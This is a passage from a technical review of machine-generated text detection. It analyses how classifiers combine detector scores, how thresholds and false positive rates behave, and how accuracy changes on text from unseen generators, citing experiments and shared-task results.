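Correlation also makes the fitted weights harder to interpret. Ong and Quek found that logistic regression gave the score from GPT-2 a large positive weight in every experiment, and inferred that GPT-2 discriminates well for many generators. GPT-2 was also the best single scoring model on average, which supports their inference. The weight alone would be weak evidence, because it describes what a score adds to the others. In the two-score example, someone who looked only at the weights might wrongly conclude that a high $s_2$ is typical of human text.

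Random forests and SVMs don't assume independence, and both can learn the correction. A tree might first separate the texts with $s_1$ near 1, then split them at an $s_2$ of about 0.5 and label the lower group machine-generated. But each split uses only one score, so a tree has to approximate the sloping boundary with steps, which takes more texts than logistic regression needs to fit two weights and a constant. An SVM without a kernel can draw the sloping line directly.

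All four methods will also classify a text that resembles neither group. For example, a text at (0, −3) has an $s_2$ about five standard deviations below the mean for human texts with the same $s_1$, and about four below the mean for machine texts. The ideal linear rule gives it a machine probability of 0.92, and naive Bayes gives it 0.004. Both methods are extrapolating, but a user can't tell that from the probabilities.

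### From a probability to a verdict

The usual threshold is 0.5, which scikit-learn applies by default for logistic regression. It minimises the total number of errors if the probabilities are accurate, but it gives equal weight to false accusations and missed machine texts. In the two-score example, the ideal rule with this threshold catches 87% of machine texts but wrongly flags 13% of human ones, a rate few schools or publishers could accept.

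Lowering the false positive rate to 1% requires a threshold of 0.94 for the ideal rule, which then catches 46% of machine texts. Naive Bayes needs a threshold of 0.985 and catches 28%, compared with 37% for $s_1$ alone. The differences between the rules are modest in AUROC but much larger at a 1% false positive rate.

In practice the bell curves are unknown, so the threshold has to come from data. The method that Saha and colleagues applied to single scores, setting the threshold on a collection of human texts, works just as well on a classifier's output. It depends only on how the output ranks the texts, so the inflated probabilities of naive Bayes don't matter and Platt scaling is unnecessary. The human texts must not be ones the classifier trained on. This is especially important for random forests, whose trees can grow until they fit the training texts almost perfectly. Human training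 texts then get machine probabilities that are too low, which makes the threshold too low, and the detector flags more human writers than intended. If human texts are scarce, a forest's training texts can still be used to set the threshold, provided each text's probability comes only from the trees whose bootstrap sample left it out.

A user who wants to read the output as a probability has to consider how common machine text is. The outputs of logistic regression and naive Bayes both depend on the share of machine texts in the training data, which is often half. Suppose a classifier trained on such data gives an essay a 0.90 probability of being machine-generated, but only 5% of the essays being checked are machine-generated. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 5/95 to account for the lower share gives odds of 0.47, or a probability of 0.32, so the essay is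 more likely to be human than machine-generated.

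## How much does a trained classifier gain over a single score?

Ong and Quek ran the most direct test by training all four classifiers on DetectGPT scores. When the scoring model was not the generator, a single score had an average AUROC of 0.61, while logistic regression on four such scores reached 0.94. This comparison overstates the classifier's advantage, because someone with the same labelled texts could have picked the best of the four scores in each experiment, which gives an average of 0.88. Among other systems that combine scores, the gains range from very large to almost nothing.

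### Ong and Quek's experiments

Ong and Quek hoped that several mismatched scores could together make up for a missing matched one. They tested this as follows:

1. Take news articles by people, either English BBC articles from the XSum dataset or German ones from the translation dataset WMT16.
2. Give the first 30 tokens of each article to one generator and let it write a continuation at temperature 1. The generators were GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and GPT-2-medium (355 million).
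3. Have T5-base rewrite every text 50 times.
4. Score every text with the three generators, BERT and RoBERTa, drop the score from the model that generated the machine texts, and train a classifier on the other four.

Three generators and two languages make six experiments. Each text has 50 rewrites, half of DetectGPT's usual number, but still needs 255 scoring passes because each of the five scoring models scores the original and every rewrite. The generators are small because Ong and Quek's hardware could not reliably run models above 400 million parameters.

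The table shows AUROCs. The "best single" column gives the highest AUROC among the four individual scores in each row, and the last column is for ordinary DetectGPT with the generator as the scoring model.

| Machine texts | Average single | Best single | Untrained median | Logistic regression | Random forest | Naive Bayes | SVM | Matched DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, English | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
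| GPT-Neo, German | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2, English | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, German | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2-medium, English | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2-medium, German | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

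The choice of classifier hardly matters. The four averages lie within 0.02 of each other, and the simplest method, logistic regression, does as well as any.

Choosing a scoring model at random gives an average AUROC of 0.61, which is low partly because some scores rank texts backwards. Reversing those scores, which a logistic regression with a single input would learn to do, would raise the average to 0.72. Choosing the best score in each experiment raises it to 0.88, though this is slightly too high because the same test texts are used to select the score and evaluate it. Combining the scores raises the average to 0.94. This last gain of 0.06 is the only part of the improvement that needs more than one score, and it is small but useful because it halves the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC.

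Combining scores without labelled texts works less well. The mean and the median of the four scores both average 0.73, and the maximum averages 0.62. Ong and Quek tried the maximum because a machine text should only need to resemble one model's output to be detected, but the maximum discards three of the four scores. The mean and the median fail when too many scores tend to be higher for human text than for machine text. Two of the four did this on GPT-2's German text, and the mean's performance fell to 0.43.

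Combining scores helped most on GPT-Neo's English text, where the four scores had AUROCs of 0.70, 0.25, 0.63 and 0.84 separately and logistic regression on all four reached 0.98. Correlation between the scores could explain the large gain, because subtracting one score from another removes some of the variation they share. For example, suppose two scores are normally distributed with equal variances, have AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.25, and have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. The best weighted difference between them has an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the best combination if they were uncorrelated. Naive Bayes ignores the correlation but still reaches 0.96 in the correlated case, because it gives the scores opposite signs and so also subtracts one from the other. Ong and Quek do not report the correlations between their scores, so this explanation is untested.

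Training hardly helped on GPT-Neo's German text. The classifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.82, compared with 0.82 for the score from GPT-2 alone and 0.77 for the untrained median. All four classifiers reached at least 0.98 on GPT-2-medium's German text, so the language alone does not explain the low results. Logistic regression reached only 0.78, though it could have nearly matched GPT-2's score by giving the other three scores no weight. This suggests that there were too few training texts to find good weights, or too few test texts to measure a difference of 0.04.

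Similarly, when Ong and Quek kept the generator's own score among the inputs, the classifiers' average AUROC rose to 0.96, just short of the 0.97 that this score achieves alone. If the scoring model is known to match the generator, these results give no reason to add a classifier.

Ong and Quek do not report how many texts they used or how they divided them between training and testing, so it is hard to say how much of this is noise. An AUROC of 0.78 would have a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 human and 100 machine test texts, and about 0.01 with 1,000 of each. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between classifiers may therefore be noise, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.94 is too large to dismiss as noise.

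### The multi-stage method

Ong and Quek also tried a fifth method, which averaged only 0.65. It goes through the scoring models from the most complex to the simplest, stops as soon as one gives the text a score below a threshold set on the training texts, and returns the mean of the scores so far. The idea was that larger models judge texts more accurately, so a low score from one of them should be enough to classify the text as human-written.

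The individual scores contradict that assumption. GPT-2-medium, the largest scoring model, usually gave GPT-Neo's English texts lower scores than human texts. Many of these machine texts would then have stopped at the first stage with a low score, and the method's AUROC on GPT-Neo's English texts was 0.36. It was also low, at 0.38, on GPT-2-medium's German texts. Logistic regression uses the same four inputs, but their weights are fitted to the training data rather than set in advance.

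### What the experiments test

In each of the six experiments, one generator wrote all the machine texts for both training and testing. When GPT-Neo is the generator, the classifier receives no scores computed by GPT-Neo, but it still learns from GPT-Neo's texts how such texts score under the other four models. The experiments are therefore same-generator tests, even though the scoring models exclude the generator. A cross-generator test would, for example, train on GPT-2's texts and test on GPT-Neo's.

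Ong and Quek acknowledge that the supervised methods assume a single generator, which can be unknown. That could suit someone who has collected examples from a spam campaign but doesn't know which model produced them. A teacher checking essays has no such sample, so the 0.94 does not apply there.

### Searching for better scores

*Ghostbuster* (2023) describes a detector that searches for useful scores instead of starting from a fixed list. It runs each text through a series of language models weaker than the generator and tries many ways of combining their word probabilities, such as averaging the ratio between two models' probabilities for the same word. A logistic regression then uses the combinations that best separate the training texts. Like Ong and Quek's method, the detector does not need probabilities from the generator, so it can be used on text from closed models.

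Ghostbuster's F1 was 0.990, compared with 0.815 for a classifier that used perplexity alone. Both classifiers were trained on labelled texts, so the difference measures the effect of the extra inputs rather than of training. The gain is large, but perplexity is a weak baseline and, as in Ong and Quek's experiments, the best available single score would have been a harder test. On text by Claude, Ghostbuster's F1 was 0.922.

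### Identifying the generator

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *LLMDet*, combined perplexities to find out which model wrote a text. A single threshold can't do this, because it divides texts into only two groups. They also wanted to avoid running large models at detection time, so they built a dictionary for each model in advance:

1. Generate thousands of texts with the model.
2. Find the word sequences of two to four tokens that occur most often in them.
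3. Give the model each sequence without its last token, and store the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

To score a new text, the program uses each dictionary to look up every token's probability given the few tokens before it, then averages the negative logarithms. This average is a proxy for the log-perplexity, but it ignores earlier context. For the word after "The cat sat on", for example, a dictionary may only contain probabilities for words that follow "sat on". The proxies from all the dictionaries go into LightGBM, a program that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

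LLMDet labeled text as human or as one of eight model families with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.881. The same classifier reached 0.947 with true perplexities instead of proxies, but these took about five times as long to compute. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 0.634. The proxies needed very little context, since dictionaries with only two-token sequences still gave 0.874. The detector mostly confused GPT-2 with OPT, and T5, Bloom and GPT-Neo with one another.

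The F1 for human text was even higher, at 0.988, but the test had a serious flaw. The human texts came from HC3, the collection of questions and answers, while the models continued openings taken from Wikipedia paragraphs and BBC news. A classifier could therefore have recognized human text by its source. The comparison among models is more reliable because all their prompts came from the same collection.

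LLMDet correctly identified 99% of human texts in its own test but did much worse on RAID, a large benchmark for detectors. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces RAID's false positive rates, which show that LLMDet flagged 96% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 75% at 0.95. Binoculars flagged fewer than 0.1% at all the thresholds listed, but its scores are on a different scale, so this alone does not show that it is the better detector. A fair comparison needs a new threshold for each detector, set on human texts like those it will check.

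### Results from competitions

Shared tasks are competitions in which organizers give every team the same training data and evaluate their detectors on hidden test texts. Because the test texts are hidden, teams can't adjust a detector until it does well on them.

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test at the 2025 edition of PAN, a series of competitions on authorship. The texts were nineteenth-century fiction, essays and news, and 14 language models wrote the machine versions of the new essays and fiction. Some of the human authors had tried to disguise their style. The organizers also told models to write like a seven-year-old or to put the verb at the end of every sentence. They withheld all texts by OpenAI's o1 models from the training data.

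Titze and Halvani (2025), in *LOG-AID*, entered a logistic regression with six inputs from Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version:

- the average negative log-likelihood under each of the two models
- the average entropy of the base model
- the average absolute difference between the two models' entropies
- the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the models' predictions differ
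- the average log-rank under the base model

These are close to the ingredients of Binoculars, which the organizers ran as a baseline:

| Detector | AUROC | Mean of five measures | False positive rate | Share of machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titze and Halvani | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.243 | 0.131 |
| Binoculars | 0.760 | 0.818 | 0.206 | 0.200 |
| Word-frequency baseline | 0.838 | 0.856 | 0.153 | 0.128 |

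The trained classifier ranks texts slightly better than Binoculars, but it wrongly flags more human texts. Part of its advantage in catching machine text therefore comes from a threshold that flags text more readily. The word-frequency baseline does better than both on every measure without using a language model's probabilities. It uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that few texts contain. Training and test texts came largely from the same collections, which may have helped a method that learns vocabulary.

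At the same competition, Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2025), in *Unibuc*, kept the standard classifiers but replaced the detector scores with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text internally. On the development set, which the teams could see, logistic regression, an SVM and two kinds of boosted trees all had mean scores between 0.992 and 0.996. The choice of classifier made almost no difference, as with Ong and Quek's scores. The team's entry scored 0.872 on the hidden test set, well above Titze and Halvani's 0.827, but the drop from the development set was far larger than any difference between the classifiers.

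The NLPCC competitions cover Chinese text. *EnsemJudge* (2026) describes the 2025 winner, a set of detectors that vote on each text, where simple features of the text determine how their votes count. The 2026 competition added a third label for human writing polished by a language model. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *EVIL-Detect for NLPCC 2026 Shared Task 6*, won it with a macro-F1 of 0.889, while the best single component of their system reached 0.841 on the same texts. That component is a language model trained to estimate how heavily AI has edited a text, so it is already much stronger than a typical detector score.

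The system combines its components with hand-written rules, not a trained classifier. It first converts the editing estimate into two labels, using a different set of thresholds for each. If the labels agree, it keeps that label. If they disagree, the decision goes to a second editing model or to a panel of nine votes, including likelihood scores and word statistics. Nearly all of the improvement was in separating polished text from fully generated text. The number of generated texts labelled as polished fell from 59 to 30, and the number of polished texts labelled as generated fell from 58 to 28. The F1 for human text fell slightly, from 0.914 to 0.904.

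On the competition's other test set, Binoculars alone had a macro-F1 of 0.393, not much better than guessing among three labels, while the full system had 0.891. A score designed to separate two groups may give polished text about the same values as human or machine text, and then no pair of thresholds can separate them. A second source of evidence matters more in such a task than when the only labels are human and machine.

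### Choosing the scoring models

A score classifier needs at least one scoring model. Running a large one takes a lot of compute, and a small one can detect machine-generated text much better. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, the published version of the study described earlier, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2024) report results with a DetectGPT-style score. OPT-125M had an average AUROC of 0.92 over all generators, while the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model had 0.54. On GPT-4 text, the smaller model had 0.90 and the larger one 0.71.

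This advantage depends on the score and on the generator. With average log-likelihood, OPT-125M again had a better average than the large model, 0.91 compared with 0.61, but both models reached 0.94 on GPT-4 text and on ChatGPT text. The large model's average is low because it did poorly on text from small generators, and 10 of the 16 generators in the study had fewer than two billion parameters. For text from a large modern generator, a small scoring model with log-likelihood seems to do as well as a large one, and it takes far less compute to run.

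Training data and model family mattered less than size. On text from the large OPT model, OPT-125M scored 0.90, GPT-Neo 0.87 and GPT-2 0.85, although GPT-2 was trained on different data. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested copies of the Pythia models saved at different stages of training. The final copy was always the worst detector, and one from the middle of training was the best. They suspect that a partly trained model has not yet fitted its training data tightly, so it still gives high probability to text from other models.

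Ong and Quek's results follow model size less closely. GPT-2 averaged 0.85, GPT-2-medium 0.60 and GPT-Neo 0.61, excluding cases where a model scored its own text. GPT-Neo is about as small as GPT-2, but it did well only in English and ranked the German texts backwards. BERT and RoBERTa, which are also small, averaged 0.45 and 0.64. They are unusual choices for scoring because they are trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, not to predict the next word.

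A classifier may also benefit from a scoring model that does poorly alone. In the example with two correlated scores, adding the one with an AUROC of 0.25 raised the result from 0.70 to 0.97. Ong and Quek expect a more varied set of scoring models to cover more generators, and they suggest looking for the smallest set that covers them all. They did not test which of their five models the classifiers needed.

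In the *Ghostbuster* experiments, removing the larger scoring model reduced performance only a little when the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts, but more when they came from another domain. A small model may therefore seem sufficient in a same-domain test but be inadequate for other kinds of writing.

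## What does the training assume about the generator?

Ong and Quek assume that a single generator wrote the machine texts, but this assumption covers only the training data. A user also needs to know how the training data must relate to the texts the classifier will check, which depends on what the classifier learns.

### The likelihood ratio

Let $s$ be the list of scores for a text. Write $p(s \mid G)$ for the distribution of those scores in text by the training generator $G$, and $p(s \mid \text{human})$ for their distribution in human text. By Bayes' theorem,

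$$\frac{P(\text{machine} \mid s)}{P(\text{human} \mid s)} = \frac{p(s \mid G)}{p(s \mid \text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{machine})}{P(\text{human})}$$

The left side is the odds that a text with these scores is machine-generated, which a probabilistic classifier estimates. The last fraction is the number of machine texts in the training data divided by the number of human texts, so it equals 1 if the two numbers are equal. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times as common these scores are in $G$'s text as in human text.

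Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds $z$ from a logistic regression estimate the log of the likelihood ratio plus a constant. *NAS-X* (2023), which uses the same identity for a different statistical problem, notes that the classifier has to be flexible enough to represent the ratio. A weighted sum is enough in the example with two correlated scores, but it may only be an approximation with real scores.

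In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) used the identity to monitor AI agents. They fitted logistic regressions to scores that rate an agent's steps, then removed the effect of the class proportions to get the likelihood ratio. A few hundred labelled examples were enough for this method to outperform the alternatives they tried.

The likelihood ratio is also the best rule to learn if $G$ is the only generator that matters. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule using the same scores catches more of $G$'s texts at the same false positive rate. This guarantee does not apply to another generator $G'$, whose texts have a different score distribution $p(s \mid G')$. The learned ratio has the wrong numerator for $G'$, although its denominator is still correct.

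### Three versions of the assumption

Three different conditions could be meant by the claim that a classifier assumes a single generator:

- One generator wrote all the machine texts in the training data.
- The generator that wrote the training texts also writes the machine texts that the classifier will check.
- Several generators write the machine texts, in the same proportions in training and in use.

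Ong and Quek's wording matches the condition that one generator wrote all the training texts. That condition isn't necessary, since all four classifiers can learn from texts by several generators, and it isn't sufficient, since the texts to be checked may come from a different generator.

If the generator is the same in training and in use, the learned ratio is the right one. This is a special case of having the same proportions in both, with one generator supplying everything. Matching proportions are therefore the more general requirement. When generators $G_1, \dots, G_K$ supply shares $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ of the machine texts, the classifier learns

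$$\frac{\sum_k \pi_k \, p(s \mid G_k)}{p(s \mid \text{human})}$$

The likelihood ratio for a mixture of generators is the average of their likelihood ratios, weighted by their shares of the machine texts. The probability that a text is machine-generated therefore depends on those shares. Suppose half the training texts are human, and a text's scores are 12 times as common in one generator's text as in human text but only 0.08 times as common in another's. If the first generator wrote all the machine texts, the probability that the text is machine-generated is 0.92. If the two generators wrote equal shares, it is 0.86, and if the first wrote only a tenth of the machine texts, it is 0.56.

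In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define machine text as a mixture of text from different language models. They argue that users usually want to know whether any language model wrote a text, not whether a particular one did. Their training texts come from GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Using a mixture avoids having to name one target model, but the training data still contain text from particular generators in particular proportions.

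Matching generators and their proportions is stricter than necessary in one respect, because a score classifier's input does not include which model wrote a text. Replacing one generator with another does not affect the classifier's expected accuracy if both produce the same distribution of scores.

Matching the generator by name isn't enough, because the same model's texts can get quite different scores when its instructions change. In *DetectZoo*, Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) ran Fast-DetectGPT on ChatGPT news texts and got an AUROC of 0.99 when ChatGPT generated the texts directly, but 0.27 when it rewrote human ones. In the formulas, $G$ therefore has to mean a model together with its prompts and settings.

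The learned ratio is correct if machine texts have the same distribution of scores in training and in use. If the distributions differ, the classifier can still be useful as long as the new generator's texts mostly fall on the machine side of the boundary.

### When a single generator is plausible

The assumption suits a spam campaign that uses one model. The messages all come from the same model, prompts and settings, so the next batch should get scores similar to those of the messages already identified.

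This assumption may not hold for long. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) uses spammers as an example of people who adapt quickly to evade automated detection. Switching to another language model is an easy way to adapt. The assumption is most plausible before spammers notice that filters are blocking their messages.

A company looking for text written by its own chatbot can safely make the training's assumption about the generator, because it knows the generator and when it changes. But the company can also use the chatbot's model for scoring, and Ong and Quek's results with matched scores suggest that the classifier may then be unnecessary.

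Schools and publishers receive text from an unknown mixture of generators. Usage figures can give a rough guide to that mixture. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, a study of detectors for Kazakh text, Ozaman (2026) cites web statistics that give ChatGPT and Gemini about 94% of AI-chatbot traffic in Kazakhstan. A detector for Kazakh schools could start from those two. But a product's share of traffic isn't the same as its share of submitted essays, and each product name covers several models that its developer replaces over time.

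### The two-score example with a second generator

Call the generator in the earlier two-score example A. Its texts average 2 on $s_1$ and 1 on $s_2$, human texts average 0 on both, and the ideal linear rule is

$$z = 3.33s_1 - 1.67s_2 - 2.5$$

Now suppose the machine texts to be checked come from generator B, whose texts average 1 on $s_1$ and 2 on $s_2$, with the same variances and correlation. B is as different from human writers as A is, and a classifier trained on B's texts would also reach an AUROC of 0.94. The table shows how rules trained on A, or not trained at all, perform on both generators. The last two columns give the share of machine texts caught when each rule's threshold is set to give a false positive rate of 13%, the ideal rule's rate at the usual probability threshold of 0.5.

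| Rule | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | Caught from A | Caught from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal linear rule for A | 0.94 | 0.50 | 87% | 13% |
| $s_1$ alone | 0.92 | 0.76 | 81% | 45% |
| Naive Bayes trained on A | 0.89 | 0.84 | 74% | 61% |
| Untrained mean of $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 0.87 | 0.87 | 68% | 68% |

The best rule for detecting text from generator A is useless on text from generator B. Subtracting some of $s_2$ helps on A but hurts on B because, among texts with an $s_1$ of 1, the average $s_2$ is 0.2 for A, 0.8 for human writers and 2 for B.

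For an average text by B, the two terms cancel, since 3.33 × 1 − 1.67 × 2 = 0. This leaves a $z$ of −2.5 and a machine probability of 0.08, the same as for an average human text. The spread of $z$ is also the same, so the rule can't separate B's texts from human texts at any threshold.

Naive Bayes loses less because it never learned the correction. Both of its weights are positive, which suits both generators. The untrained mean weights the scores equally, so it works equally well on A and B. The ideal rule's AUROC is 0.07 higher than the mean's on A and 0.37 lower on B.

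An AUROC of exactly 0.50 is a result of the numbers chosen for B. Suppose another generator's texts differ from human texts by $\delta'$ on average, with the same variances and correlation. A linear rule with weights $w$ then has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta'}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances. The result depends on whether the new generator differs from human text in the direction that the weights reward:

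| Average $s_1$ and $s_2$ of the new generator | AUROC, ideal rule for A | AUROC, untrained mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

A different generator can therefore be easier to detect than the one in training. Text from a generator that averages 3 and 1 on the two scores differs from human text in the same way as A's, but by more. The generator in the bottom row is more worrying. Both scores are higher in its text than in human text, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.96 when used alone, yet the trained rule tends to rate the human text as more likely to be machine-generated. Checking that each score still points in the right direction is therefore not enough to show that a combination of them does.

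### Why the false positive rate stays the same

When only the generator changes, the classifier flags the same share of human texts as before. Let $R$ be the set of score combinations that it flags. Then

$$\text{false positive rate} = \int_R p(s \mid \text{human})\, ds \qquad\qquad \text{true positive rate} = \int_R p(s \mid G')\, ds$$

Training and the choice of threshold fix $R$. After that, a new generator $G'$ changes only the true positive rate, so any loss in performance comes entirely from missed machine texts.

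In the two-score example, suppose the classifier checks 500 human texts and 500 machine texts. It flags 66 of the human texts regardless of the generator. If A wrote the machine texts, it also flags 434 of those, so 87% of all flagged texts are machine-generated. If B wrote them, it flags only 66, so half of the flagged texts are human and a flag is no better than chance. A school that only monitors how often the detector flags known human essays would not notice this change.

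Zhou and colleagues use this separation to control false positives. Their detector standardises its score in the same way as Fast-DetectGPT, but replaces the log probabilities with the output of a language model fine-tuned on labelled texts. They compare a new text's score with the scores of $m$ human texts and compute

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of human texts with a higher score}}{1 + m}$$

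If nine of 999 human texts score higher than the new text, the p-value is 0.01. The detector flags a text if its p-value is no higher than the chosen false positive rate. As with Saha and colleagues' thresholds, this step uses no machine texts.

With the limit at 1%, the detector caught between 83% and 99% of the machine texts in each of the eight domains in Zhou and colleagues' own collection. They then tested it on 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from the RAID benchmark:

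| Chosen limit | False positive rate on RAID | GPT-4 texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 45% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 78% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 91% |

The share of machine texts caught at the 1% false-positive limit fell sharply, while false positives stayed close to that limit. GPT-4 was not among the training generators, but RAID also has different human texts and generation settings, and some of its texts contain deliberate attempts to fool detectors. The new generator may therefore explain only part of the fall.

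On a single Kazakh benchmark, Ozaman's released detector flags a text if either a fine-tuned classifier's score or a zero-shot score exceeds its threshold. It flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85% of texts from generators in its training data. It caught 93% of texts from two Gemma models that were absent from training, but only 61% from two Kazakh-built models, KazLLM and Sherkala, that were also absent. The Gemma models are related to Gemini, which supplied much of the training text, while both Kazakh-built models come from the Llama family, which supplied none. Ozaman chose the detector's configuration knowing the test results, so the exact figures may be optimistic, but they still show that a generator new to a classifier isn't necessarily hard to detect.

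The false positive rate stays fixed only if the human texts stay the same. When Ozaman cut human passages to their first 50 words, one fine-tuned detector's false positive rate rose from 7.6% to 24.4% at its default threshold. Retraining can also change the rate, because it changes $R$. In the two-score example, a classifier retrained on B would still flag 13% of human texts, though not all the same ones.

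### Learning about a new generator from unlabelled text

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied this kind of change in other settings. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) simulates it by adding positive documents to one of two categories, or removing them from it, while keeping the distribution of negative documents fixed. If the positive documents are machine texts and the categories are generators, this corresponds to changing the mixture of generators.

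Hammoudeh and Lowd show that a classifier can adapt to such a change without labelled examples of the new positive class. Their method requires the negative class to stay the same. It also requires unlabelled examples from before and after the change, and an estimate of how common the positive class is. They developed it for problems with no labelled negative examples. Developers of text detectors usually have labelled human texts, which makes the problem easier.

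The method subtracts the human texts from the incoming mixture. Suppose 30% of incoming texts are machine-generated, and some range of scores contains 5% of human texts but 20% of all incoming texts. Human texts in that range make up 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% of all incoming texts. The other 20% − 3.5% = 16.5% must be machine texts, so the range contains 16.5/30 = 55% of the new generator's texts. The likelihood ratio is 55/5 = 11, so the classifier should treat scores in this range as strong evidence of machine text.

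Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on spam email and other data, not on detector scores. For text detection, the share of machine texts would be hard to know. If it were 20% instead of 30% in the example, the same calculation would give a ratio of 16. The human texts would also have to match the incoming ones in topic and length. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that when both classes can change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without further data or assumptions.

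### Scores that reverse direction

Generator B is invented, but real scores also change direction between generators. In Ong and Quek's English data, the score from GPT-2-medium had an AUROC of 0.93 on that model's own text but 0.25 on GPT-Neo's. In their German data, the score from GPT-Neo had an AUROC of 0.95 on that model's own text but 0.28 on GPT-2's and 0.31 on GPT-2-medium's.

A classifier does worse than guessing on a generator whose scores are reversed relative to those it was trained on. Suppose the scores from GPT-2-medium follow bell curves of equal width. AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.25 then mean its own texts average 2.1 standard deviations above human texts, while GPT-Neo's average 1.0 below. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of human texts and texts by GPT-2-medium would have its threshold halfway between the two averages. It would catch 85% of GPT-2-medium's texts and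 wrongly flag 15% of human ones, but catch only 2% of GPT-Neo's.

Reversals also occur with much larger generators. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, took 1,000 blog posts by people and had four models imitate them. Each model saw between one and three other posts by the same blogger, then continued the first 30 tokens of a post. These are the AUROCs of four scores:

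| Score | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| LRR | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The human posts and the task were the same for all four models, so the differences within a row come from the generators. LRR is usually higher for Qwen's posts than for human ones, and usually lower for GPT-4o's. Entropy shows the opposite pattern. Only Fast-DetectGPT stays above 0.5 for all four models, and it is barely above 0.5 for GPT-4o.

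Gao and colleagues attribute reversals to imitation, arguing that some features separate human and machine text in one direction in general writing and in the opposite direction when a model copies a personal style. Ebrahimi and colleagues' results also suggest that the task matters. When models rewrote news articles, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.69 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.27 for ChatGPT. When the models generated articles directly, its AUROC was at least 0.89 for all six generators tested, and simpler scores such as log-likelihood and LRR also stayed above 0.5. Reversals also occurred without rewriting or style imitation, when Ong and Quek's generators continued the openings of news articles.

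A learned weight keeps the sign it got in training. A logistic regression trained on LRR alone with Qwen's posts would learn a positive weight, and its AUROC on GPT-4o's posts would be 0.20. If it were trained on GPT-4o's posts instead, it would learn a negative weight, and its AUROC would be 0.80 on those posts but 0.05 on Qwen's. If the training data included posts from both models, the single weight could still work for only one of them. A random forest could work for both if the human scores lie between those of the two models.

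One reversed score doesn't necessarily reverse the verdict of a classifier that uses several. It pushes the log-odds towards human, but the other scores can outweigh it, depending on the sizes of the weights and how far each score moves. Ong and Quek's GPT-2 score is a promising candidate for outweighing a reversed score, because its AUROC was at least 0.70 for every generator in both languages. But their results don't show how often it would be enough, because they don't include cross-generator tests or details of the other weights.

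## How much accuracy is lost on text from another generator?

A classifier trained on a single detector score often loses little accuracy on text from another generator. In *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained each logistic regression on the log-likelihoods of human texts and texts from one of five generators, then tested it on all five. On average, F1 was less than 0.01 lower when the training and test generators differed. With Fast-DetectGPT as the score, the largest drop for any pair of generators was 0.23. Classifiers that use other features, such as sentence embeddings or counts of linguistic features, also do much worse on some new generators.

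The losses of 0.01 and 0.23 are differences between the results of two classifiers on the same test texts, one trained on text from the generator that wrote them and one trained on text from a different generator. Comparing one classifier's results on two generators would be misleading. If a classifier trained on Llama's text does worse on GPT-4o-mini's, GPT-4o-mini's text may be harder to detect, and training on it might not help.

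### One threshold for six generators

In 2023, He and colleagues tested this loss with six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, ChatGLM, Dolly, GPT4All and StableLM. They collected 3,000 human texts (1,000 essays, 1,000 stories and 1,000 news articles) and had each chatbot write its own versions from prompts that gave only a length and a subject or headline. They computed the detector scores with GPT-2-medium and trained a separate logistic regression on each type of score.

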